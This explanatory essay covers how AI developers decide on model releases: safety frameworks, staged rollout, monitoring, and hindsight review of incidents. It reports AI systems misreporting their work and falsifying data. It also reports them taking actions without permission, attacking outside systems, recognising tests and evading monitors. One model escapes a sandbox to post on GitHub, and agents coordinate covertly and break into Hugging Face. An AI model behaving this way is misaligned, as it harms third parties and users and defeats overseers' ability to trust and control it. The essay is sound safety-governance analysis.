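The leading developers have published frameworks for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model can reach a High or Critical level in each. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

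The company turns test results into a level by comparing them with reference scores, often those of human experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge with a reference score of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many questions because of its safety training. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. This is a cautious way to handle uncertainty, since someone might find a way round the refusals. Astra passed the reference score on three of four such tests, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology.

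The launch condition is less exact. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Careful people could disagree about that judgment.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also starts from dangerous abilities. Under its September 2025 version, when a model reaches a critical capability level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

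Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic withdrew the commitment in February 2026. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe". This is marginal-risk reasoning and has the weakness described above.

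All three frameworks leave out most of the failures that users are likely to meet. OpenAI's April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 15 injuries in the worked example fall far below that, as do deleted files, invented court cases and flattery. Developers test for many of these failures, but a model could become much worse in these respects without crossing any of the thresholds.

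In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's change was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An unnamed safety researcher thought it reasonable to address the problem through terms of service and noted that persuasion is hard to test before release. The difficulty of testing is a fair reason not to set a numerical threshold, but it doesn't justify having no launch condition.

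### GPT-6 Astra: delayed, then released with restrictions

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its security. On August 7 the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It slowed the model's development, expanded its tests, and stopped internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

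By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

Some of the evidence was weaker than it looked. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but it may have learned about some of those flaws in training. So OpenAI built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate trial, experts had Astra attack a web browser without advice. It broke in after 29 hours, but the experts then found that its copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours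 to defeat the official version.

In independent tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that criminals could use the model to do meaningful damage to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have used the second finding to argue for a lower rating, and to its credit it didn't.

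OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. Selected organisations got it first, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to use a programme called Daybreak Blue to extend them to organisations doing defensive work. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a sample attack that proves a flaw is real, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue.

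OpenAI acknowledged to reporters that these restrictions would also stop some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing their own security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The safeguards could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI also forecast Astra's own misbehaviour by simulating staff coding tasks. Among 54,218 tasks, an automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 30% and 70%. If these rates held for the public, every million tasks that people did with the old model instead of the new one would include about 720 more serious failures. This is a reason not to delay release, although OpenAI warned that its staff's work is a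 poor guide to public use.

The monitor relied on the model's chain of thought, which is less revealing in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour. Some of it is probably real, because Astra also did better in tests that measured its actions. In simulated office work without special instructions to seek approval, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, compared with 38% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

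Outside evaluators were less reassuring. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it was being tested in about half of the samples. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

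The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. A later AISI report found that Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's own test had suggested the opposite. It planted tempting targets outside the assigned task, and GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55% of runs while Astra never did.

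Before the launch, OpenAI knew that Astra might attack systems it had no permission to touch, but had contradictory evidence about how often this would happen. It released the model mainly because Astra respected restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of its tests. By this "no worse than the last model" rule, however, Astra had failed on monitoring. Transformer objected that researchers could neither understand the model nor confidently control it. Good evidence supported the restrictions on cybersecurity work. The case for trusting Astra's behaviour on long, unsupervised tasks was much weaker, because it depended on tests that Astra could often recognise.

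### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, notes that the model had improved on "laziness", or giving up on tasks too early. Jain said OpenAI had to find "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding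 laziness".

Overstepping is worse when the agent also misreports what it did. A user can often recover from an agent that oversteps and admits it, because they know what to repair. If the agent deletes a folder and reports that it only tidied up, the user may not find out until the backups have expired. Dishonest reports make failures slower to detect and harder to reverse, so even a modest increase in their rate can justify holding a model back.

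OpenAI's evidence came from its own pre-release tests, which identified two kinds of failure and showed that both had become more common than in GPT-6 Astra. The tests could not show which users would have been affected. Neither kind of failure is one of the three dangers that the Preparedness Framework tracks, so OpenAI evidently applies other standards as well. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders don't know what that standard was.

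Experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it odd that anyone would debate releasing it. The comparison is persuasive for a known and serious defect, but all brakes fail occasionally, and regulators accept cars whose brakes fail rarely enough. Baronchelli acknowledged that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

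Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause. OpenAI intended to keep building on the same base model, so it would need new tests that it had not used in training to show that a later version was more honest.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the card's finding that the new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI released them anyway. The decline may have been smaller than GPT-6.1's, or the company may have thought the benefits outweighed it. Either could be a good reason, but a rule against getting worse on honesty would have blocked both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz adds that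 the models may have got worse even where scores are equal, because newer models are better at recognising tests.

### Competition and the power to stop a launch

Cancelling GPT-6.1 had commercial drawbacks for OpenAI. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) notes that the news came the day before the company's annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but calls it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one to make it. A company with less money or a weaker product might have decided differently.

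The pressure to release is partly a coordination problem. Suppose two companies each have a flawed model that they could fix in a month. A company that waits alone loses customers, and the public still gets the other company's flawed model. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other and the public gets two better models. Each company might therefore refuse to pause alone but accept a rule that binds both. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argued in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough and that governments should step in.

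In August 2026 the US government had little formal role in deciding whether a model was released. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the Astra delay. Officials were working on a process for evaluating models before release, but companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would have access to the models. Developers have legal duties, but most apply after something has gone wrong.

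Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for clear regulation led by governments instead of AI companies. Barez wanted independent oversight but worried that companies might shape the rules for their own benefit. An outside regulator may also delay releases too much, because officials get the blame for a disaster they allowed but rarely for a useful product they held up. The regulator would need far more time with each model than the three days Apollo had.

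Outside oversight seems most justified for the risks that the frameworks call severe, because the people who would suffer from a major cyberattack mostly have no contract with the developer and no say in the launch. It is harder to justify for rude replies, because customers can leave. Failures like deleted files and false reports fall in between, since they can badly hurt individual users without threatening thousands of people at once. Before testing for these failures begins, developers could at least publish the result that would stop a launch and the name of the person who can stop it. Without that commitment, a company can too easily explain away a warning when the other numbers look good, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it launched an overly flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' misgivings.

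## Releasing in stages and catching what was not foreseen

A staged release lets a developer check the results before widening access further. *Iterative deployment* is the broader policy of releasing systems early and often, so that developers can apply what they learn from problems in use to later versions. Its supporters argue that some problems appear only in real use. Critics object that the people who run into those problems never agreed to be part of an experiment.

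### The case for learning from use

OpenAI is the policy's best-known defender. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities, to arrive in a single leap. It thought the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with more caution than they deserved. OpenAI now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems. It thinks "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because using each system teaches people how to make the next one safe and early release gives society time to adapt.

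OpenAI's experience gives some support to the argument for releasing in stages. After two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3 and other models, the company reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff in 2026 is a more detailed example. OpenAI had told it to post the results of a programming experiment only on the company's internal chat. The instructions for the public contest it was working on were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed those instead, and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. Earlier models had given up when a sandbox blocked them.

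OpenAI built new tests from such failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught far more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases, so OpenAI restored limited access.

Agents were already known to exceed their instructions, but staff use showed how persistent this model could be. That is a good argument for limited, monitored use and a weaker one for early public release, because OpenAI learned this from its own employees' use. Even then, the failure affected outsiders. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used its method in their own entries.

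### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. The company worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released four versions of the model over nine months. It released the smallest, with 124 million parameters, immediately and the largest, with 1.5 billion, last.

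Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums and worked with four outside research groups. It found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. It saw no significant steps towards misuse, though it acknowledged that it couldn't easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals. Students at two universities replicated the model, and one group published its version, so holding back the largest model could delay access to the technology but not prevent it.

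OpenAI now attributes its caution over GPT-2 to its old belief in a single leap. Miles Brundage, who helped write the 2019 report and later led the company's policy research, disputes this. According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*, he argues that the GPT-2 release was itself incremental and that the caution was responsible. The 2019 report mostly supports him on the first point, since OpenAI used what it learned from the smaller models to decide about releasing the larger ones. Whether the caution was responsible is harder to settle, because there would have been little misuse whether the model was harmless or the precaution worked.

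### What the critics object to

In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi imagines a drug company that sells a medicine with known safety problems and promises to improve it gradually. Regulators would not allow this. Drug companies first test a medicine on volunteers who have given informed consent, and Mizrahi wants AI companies to test their products the same way.

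The comparison with medicines makes a strong point about consent, but it doesn't rule out learning from use. Mizrahi notes that researchers keep studying medicines after approval, partly to learn about their long-term effects. Drug regulation therefore resembles a staged release in which the company must produce evidence before each expansion.

Consent also makes a trial less representative. People who volunteer to test a chatbot are probably more experienced and enthusiastic than average, so a developer could learn little from them about lonely teenagers. And volunteers can't consent for anyone else. Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology) that generative AI is an experiment on all of society, while regulation leaves much of the responsibility for safety with individuals.

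OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had argued for releasing systems and getting "feedback while the stakes are relatively low". Matthew Raine challenged this before a US Senate subcommittee, asking, "low stakes for who?" (*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine, 2025). His son Adam had died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The stakes can be low for most users but extreme for a few, and what developers learn from the harm comes too late to help those few.

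Describing a harm as a lesson from a release can also make it sound new when it was already known. For example, researchers had described emotional dependence on chatbots by 2022. A developer can fairly claim to have learned something from a release if its hazard analysis did not include the failure, or if the failure was much more or less common than it had forecast. Outsiders can check this only if the developer publishes the analysis and the forecast before the release.

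Competition adds to the problem. Raine, citing press reports, testified that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to launch ahead of Google. Once one company has released a product, its rivals have a reason to offer at least as much, and they can cite that product to argue that their own release adds little risk. A release meant as a cautious experiment could therefore speed up other companies' releases, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

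### The usual stages

A careful release has about four stages. The stopping rules in this table are examples.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the system fails on long tasks with wide access | It acts outside the systems it may use |
| Invited testers | How it fails in unfamiliar workplaces, and how people get round its safeguards | Testers find a reliable way round a safeguard |
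| Small share of traffic | How often it fails, compared with the forecast and the old version | Failures reach a number set in advance |
| Full release | Rare failures, slow harms and new uses | Failures pass the same limits, or a new severe kind appears |

The first stage, internal use, needs its own test before it begins, because staff often give a model more access than customers do. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now requires models like GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them.

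Invited testers may hesitate to publish bad results if the developer can end their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access. What testers can find also depends on who they are. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, reported that the preview of GPT-5.6 had been limited to about 20 vetted partners. Within days of the wide release, users began reporting deleted files. The preview partners probably included few people who would give an agent full access to files they had no other copy of.

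A stage must also last long enough for the developer to learn from it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. GPT-2's staged release took nine months, but OpenAI planned only days for the first stage of GPT-6 Astra. A few days is enough time to notice a sudden rise in common failures, but not much else.

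### What a 1% stage reveals in a week

Suppose an assistant gives ten million replies a day, and the developer switches a random 1% of its traffic to a new model for a week. The new model gives 700,000 replies. If a failure occurs in a fraction r of replies, the expected number of failures is 700,000 × r, and the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−700,000r).

| Failure rate | Expected failures in the 1% stage | Chance of at least one | Expected failures in a week of full release |
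|---|---|---|---|
| 35 per 100,000 | 245 | Almost 100% | 24,500 |
| 1 per 100,000 | 7 | 99.9% | 700 |
| 1 per million | 0.7 | 50% | 70 |
| 1 per ten million | 0.07 | 7% | 7 |

Somebody also has to notice the failures. If monitors and users notice only one in 20, the chance that they catch at least one instance of a failure with a rate of 1 per 100,000 falls from 99.9% to about 30%.

A week without failures at a 1% stage could still be followed by up to about 300 failures in the first week of full release. If the stage handled 700,000 requests, the rule of three leaves open any failure rate up to about 3 in 700,000, and full release has 100 times as much traffic. The figure of 300 is therefore the same for a service of any size.

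Gradual declines are also hard to see. If the old model fails 10 times per 100,000 replies and the new one 11 times, the developer should expect 77 failures in the week instead of 70. Chance alone typically moves the count by about eight. The stage would have to run for nearly six weeks before the expected rise was twice the usual random variation.

Some harms develop too slowly for a developer to find by checking one week's replies, however many it checks. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* gives the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply passes a standard safety test, but together the conversations could gradually change the student. To find such harms, the developer has to follow the same people for months and compare them with similar people who don't use the companion.

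Harms to non-users are missing from user reports because the people harmed, such as the victim of a fake sexual video, can't report them through the product. A developer therefore needs a way for outsiders to complain, and graders that look for harm to people who aren't in the conversation.

### Stopping rules set in advance

A limit is harder to relax if the developer sets it before the stage begins.

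Suppose the forecast for some failure is 2 per 100,000 replies, or 14 in the week. The developer could decide to pause if the count reaches 23. If the forecast is right, chance alone would trigger a pause less than 2% of the time. If the true rate is twice the forecast, the rule would trigger a pause about 85% of the time. Staff can pause as soon as they find the 23rd failure, even before the week ends, because the count can only go up.

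A severe failure needs a lower limit, perhaps a single confirmed case. The rule also has to cover doubtful cases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for the company's own training and testing. When a monitor finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work. Favouring safety in this way when nobody is sure could work equally well for a public release.

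### Watching a system in use

After release, developers rely partly on automatic classifiers. OpenAI's internal system starts with detectors that use little computing power and inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI models, which examine the whole sequence of actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

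OpenAI runs a similar system whenever the public uses GPT-6 Astra with tools. OpenAI says the system can stop a task, and a ChatGPT or Codex user may then have to review the action before the model continues. Such monitors can prevent a failure nobody predicted. But they are imperfect, and in OpenAI's tests Astra could sometimes evade them when told to.

User reports can reveal failures that no classifier was built to detect, but they are noisy. Privacy rules can also make the reports hard to investigate. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that its privacy controls limit when engineers can read conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. These limits protect users, but they mean a developer may know that people are unhappy without being able to see why.

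Public discussion is another source of evidence about unforeseen harms. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and collected about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI. They found growing concern about agents causing privacy and security breaches, employers adopting AI too early, and grief after companies discontinued AI companions. This grief shows that withdrawing a system can also hurt people.

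When the researchers checked 50 posts the filter had selected, 15 weren't about AI harm. Of 50 posts it had rejected, one was relevant, and it rejected so many posts that it could have missed about 100,000 relevant ones. Reddit's users are also younger and more often male and American than the general public. The method is useful for noticing new kinds of harm but, like incident records, it can't give a failure rate.

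A developer can measure failure rates by rerunning the graders from its forecast on real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did. One day of the imaginary assistant's 1% stage would be enough to reveal an error as large as the one they found for calculator hacking, since the developer would expect about two cases and find about 35.

### How quickly developers find problems

The published cases suggest that a failure affecting everyone can surface within days, while one affecting a small share of users can last for weeks. OpenAI recognised within about two days of completing the rollout that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was too flattering. A bug that lowered the quality of some answers from Anthropic's Claude models lasted from August 5 to September 4, according to the company's *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the bug initially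 affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026 with Claude Code, its coding agent. LeadDev reported that the first of three faults reached users in early March, and the company fixed the last on April 20. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but couldn't at first distinguish them from normal variation. Neither its tests nor use by its own staff initially reproduced the faults. Each fault affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

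These faults were not part of a staged release, but they show a drawback of releasing in stages. Limiting a change to a few users reduces the harm but also hides the problem in the company's overall figures. Suppose 1% of replies normally lead to a complaint, and a bug doubles this rate for 0.8% of requests. The overall complaint rate rises from 1% to 1.008%, which is too small a change to notice. The developer has to compare the affected group with everyone else, and should avoid introducing several changes at once.

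These cases probably make detection look faster than it is. Companies can't report a problem they never found, and a drop in answer quality is easier for users to notice than a slow change in their own behaviour.

### When users like the failure

In an A/B test, a developer randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company measured in such tests: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. These measures work well for failures that annoy people but badly for flattery, because people often enjoy it.

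Suppose users approve of 70% of the old model's replies. The new model is identical, except that in 5% of conversations it praises a bad plan instead of pointing out the flaw. Users approve of 90% of those replies, so overall approval rises by 0.05 × 20, or one percentage point. The failure appears in the test results as an improvement, and a larger test would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

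Another problem with the GPT-4o update was that OpenAI added users' ratings to the training rewards and then used ratings to help judge the result. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would naturally do well. OpenAI admits in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

This can get worse over several releases. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) warns that when developers train new models on data that users have in effect selected, those choices act as a hidden reward that can conflict with safety training. Training on what users approve of tends to remove only the failures they notice.

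A developer can avoid some of this by measuring the suspected failure separately. It could give both versions the same messages from people with bad plans, count how often each version endorses the plans, and refuse to launch the new one if it endorses them more often, even if it is popular with users. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good.

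### When a release cannot be undone

Staged release depends on the developer being able to withdraw the model if problems appear. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can do this within hours or days. But if it publishes the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. It usually can't monitor those copies either, and users can remove the safeguards by training the model further.

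Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, first as an online service and later as downloadable weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. This kind of staged release depends on keeping the weights secure until the developer chooses to release them.

Developers can also release weights gradually by publishing smaller, weaker models first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. OpenAI couldn't take back a model once it was published, but it could study each one before deciding on the next. This works only if the smaller models fail in the same ways as the larger ones, which isn't the case when new abilities appear suddenly with size.

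Open weights let outside researchers study the model and let users keep it if the company stops offering it. But the developer has to do more before release, because it can't rely on fixing problems later. OpenAI says that a developer considering open weights should take into account how a malicious user could feasibly modify the model. In practice, that means testing versions that the developer has deliberately retrained to misbehave.

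Staged release also doesn't work when even one failure would be intolerable, such as an agent shutting down a hospital's computers, because the problem might not show up until the harm was done. OpenAI acknowledges that some future models may pose unacceptable risks despite their benefits, and suggests releasing them only to trusted users or in restricted settings. It took this approach with Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't always prevent harm either, as the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing showed.

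A developer can still learn from a limited release if it counts the attempts that its safeguards block. Suppose a 1% release has 70 blocked attempts at a dangerous action in a week, and separate tests suggest that the safeguards miss one attempt in 1,000. The developer should expect about 0.07 successful attacks that week, so it will probably see none. At full release, it should expect about 7,000 attempts and seven successes a week. The developer can work this out before anyone is hurt, but only if its estimate of the miss rate is right. That estimate is much less trustworthy if the model can evade monitoring.

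## Judging past failures: what was known before release

Monitoring and staged release don't catch every problem, and after a serious failure the developer may say that nobody could have foreseen it. An outsider can test that claim by finding out what people knew before the release decision, when they learned it and what they could have done about it.

### Five questions

| Question | What the answer shows |
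|---|---|
| When did someone first publish a finding of this kind of failure? | Whether a competent developer could have known about it |
| When did someone inside the company first notice a sign of it? | Whether this developer did know |
| Did a suitable test exist, and did the company run it? | Whether the company could have measured the problem |
| Who had the power to stop or change the release, and what did they know? | Whether the warning reached anyone who could use it |
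| What would acting have cost? | Whether going ahead was reasonable anyway |

Whether a failure had precedents depends on how broadly one describes it. An agent's deletion of Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025 has no precedent if described in that much detail, but many if described as "an AI system did something its user disliked". A fair description is one a developer could have written a test for, such as "a coding agent changes a live database during a code freeze".

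Evidence that a failure was foreseeable has to date from before the release decision. People often call a failure predictable after it has happened, which doesn't show that anyone warned of it beforehand. Internal signals are harder to date because outsiders usually learn of them only from leaks, court documents or the company's own post-mortem. There may have been internal signals even if none have come to light.

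Without the last question, anyone using this method would condemn every developer that released a system despite a warning. Nearly every system has some known risk, and a developer that withheld all of those would release almost nothing.

### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. In an experiment Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski published in 1995, one group read evidence about whether a city should pay for an extra precaution against flooding, and about three quarters of them thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Another group read the same evidence but also learned that a flood had occurred, and most of them judged the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

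Knowing about hindsight bias does little to remove it, so an investigator needs to guard against it by counting the warnings about failures that never happened.

Suppose a company has released 50 updates. Its testers had doubts about 20 of them, of which three went badly wrong and 17 were false alarms. One of the other 30 also went badly wrong. Someone who studies only the four bad releases will see that the testers had doubts about three of them but won't see the 17 false alarms, and may conclude that the company ignored an obvious danger.

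The company should have listened to its testers, even though most of their warnings were false alarms. An update they doubted had a 15% chance of going wrong, compared with about 3% for the others. If a week's delay costs $100,000, a bad release costs $2 million and the extra week would prevent half of the bad releases, then delaying a doubted update would avoid an average of $150,000 in losses, which is more than the delay costs. Delaying one of the other updates would avoid only about $33,000.

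Companies rarely publish the number of false alarms, so outsiders often have to judge a past failure without it. They can still consider how specific a warning was. A warning that names the product, the failure and the change that would cause it is much less likely to come true by luck than a vague worry, which fits almost any later failure.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out its update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. By April 27, the company could see that the model was flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage and began the rollback on April 28.

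Researchers had been measuring sycophancy since 2022. OpenAI acknowledged in its post-mortem that staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". The company had also already included a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not made that work part of its release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

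Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists two sets of test questions on sycophancy that were available to any developer. Running them would have taken OpenAI very little effort, but they might not have revealed the problem. Such tests mainly check whether a model changes its answers to suit the user's views. A model could do fairly well on them and still applaud someone's decision to stop taking medication, as ChatGPT reportedly did after the update.

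Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly identified the problem as sycophancy. Most of the company's other tests looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. OpenAI released it based on those results, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

It is hard to say how unreasonable that decision was at the time. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch, but did not say how often its testers had been uneasy about an update that turned out well. If they were uneasy about every update, their unease was weak evidence that this one would fail. Still, waiting had little downside, because users would have kept the previous version, which OpenAI restored within days anyway.

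In the same post-mortem, OpenAI wrote, "We can't predict every issue." It contrasted the severe risks it tests for extensively with "more subtle or emerging issues, like changes in tone or style", which it often discovers through real use. This is true in general, but it describes sycophancy poorly, because the company had discussed sycophancy internally and forbidden it in its own rules.

OpenAI has a better argument that the cause was hard to foresee. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and the company thinks that together they may have caused the flattery. Someone who read the training plan could easily have missed that. But OpenAI had the finished model and could have measured how much it flattered people without predicting how the changes would interact.

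The severity of the failure may also have been harder to foresee than the failure itself. Flattery matters far more when someone asks whether to stop taking medication than when they ask about a poem. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

Nearly all the evidence about what happened inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI itself. Georgetown Law asks what the company's internal documents show about sycophancy before April 25 and who authorised the release, but OpenAI didn't answer either question in its post-mortem. On the published evidence, sycophancy was a known kind of failure that OpenAI didn't test for. The testers' unease makes the decision to release look worse, but it was too vague to count as a warning about sycophancy.

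### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities internally, with some safeguards switched off, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that had no part in the tests. OpenAI had no release decision to make, but it had to decide several times whether to let the tests continue. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

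| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they shouldn't |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and they shut it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
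| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were involved, and it begins shutting down the tests |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) noted that safety researchers had been warning of such incidents for years. Fortune published this the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so it is weak evidence by itself, but OpenAI also traces part of the problem back a decade. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies reward hacking as a main cause and cites the company's earlier work, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. That example is too general to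 have given anyone reason to expect an attack on another company.

The internal signals were much more specific. The first came more than six weeks before the break-in, and the June alert came two weeks before it. The decision on June 27 is only partly defensible, because the responders had already investigated the June alert and traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board and moving through the company's network. They knew that the agents were doing something nobody had intended. In the decision's defense, agents taking a hacking test will naturally do things that look suspicious to a security monitor, and most such alerts may be harmless, though OpenAI hasn't said how many similar ones turned out to be.

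By July 5 it was clear that agents had broken into an internal service. This time OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. It restarted the tests two days later. These repairs addressed this break-in but not the broader problem that the agents kept looking for ways past their limits.

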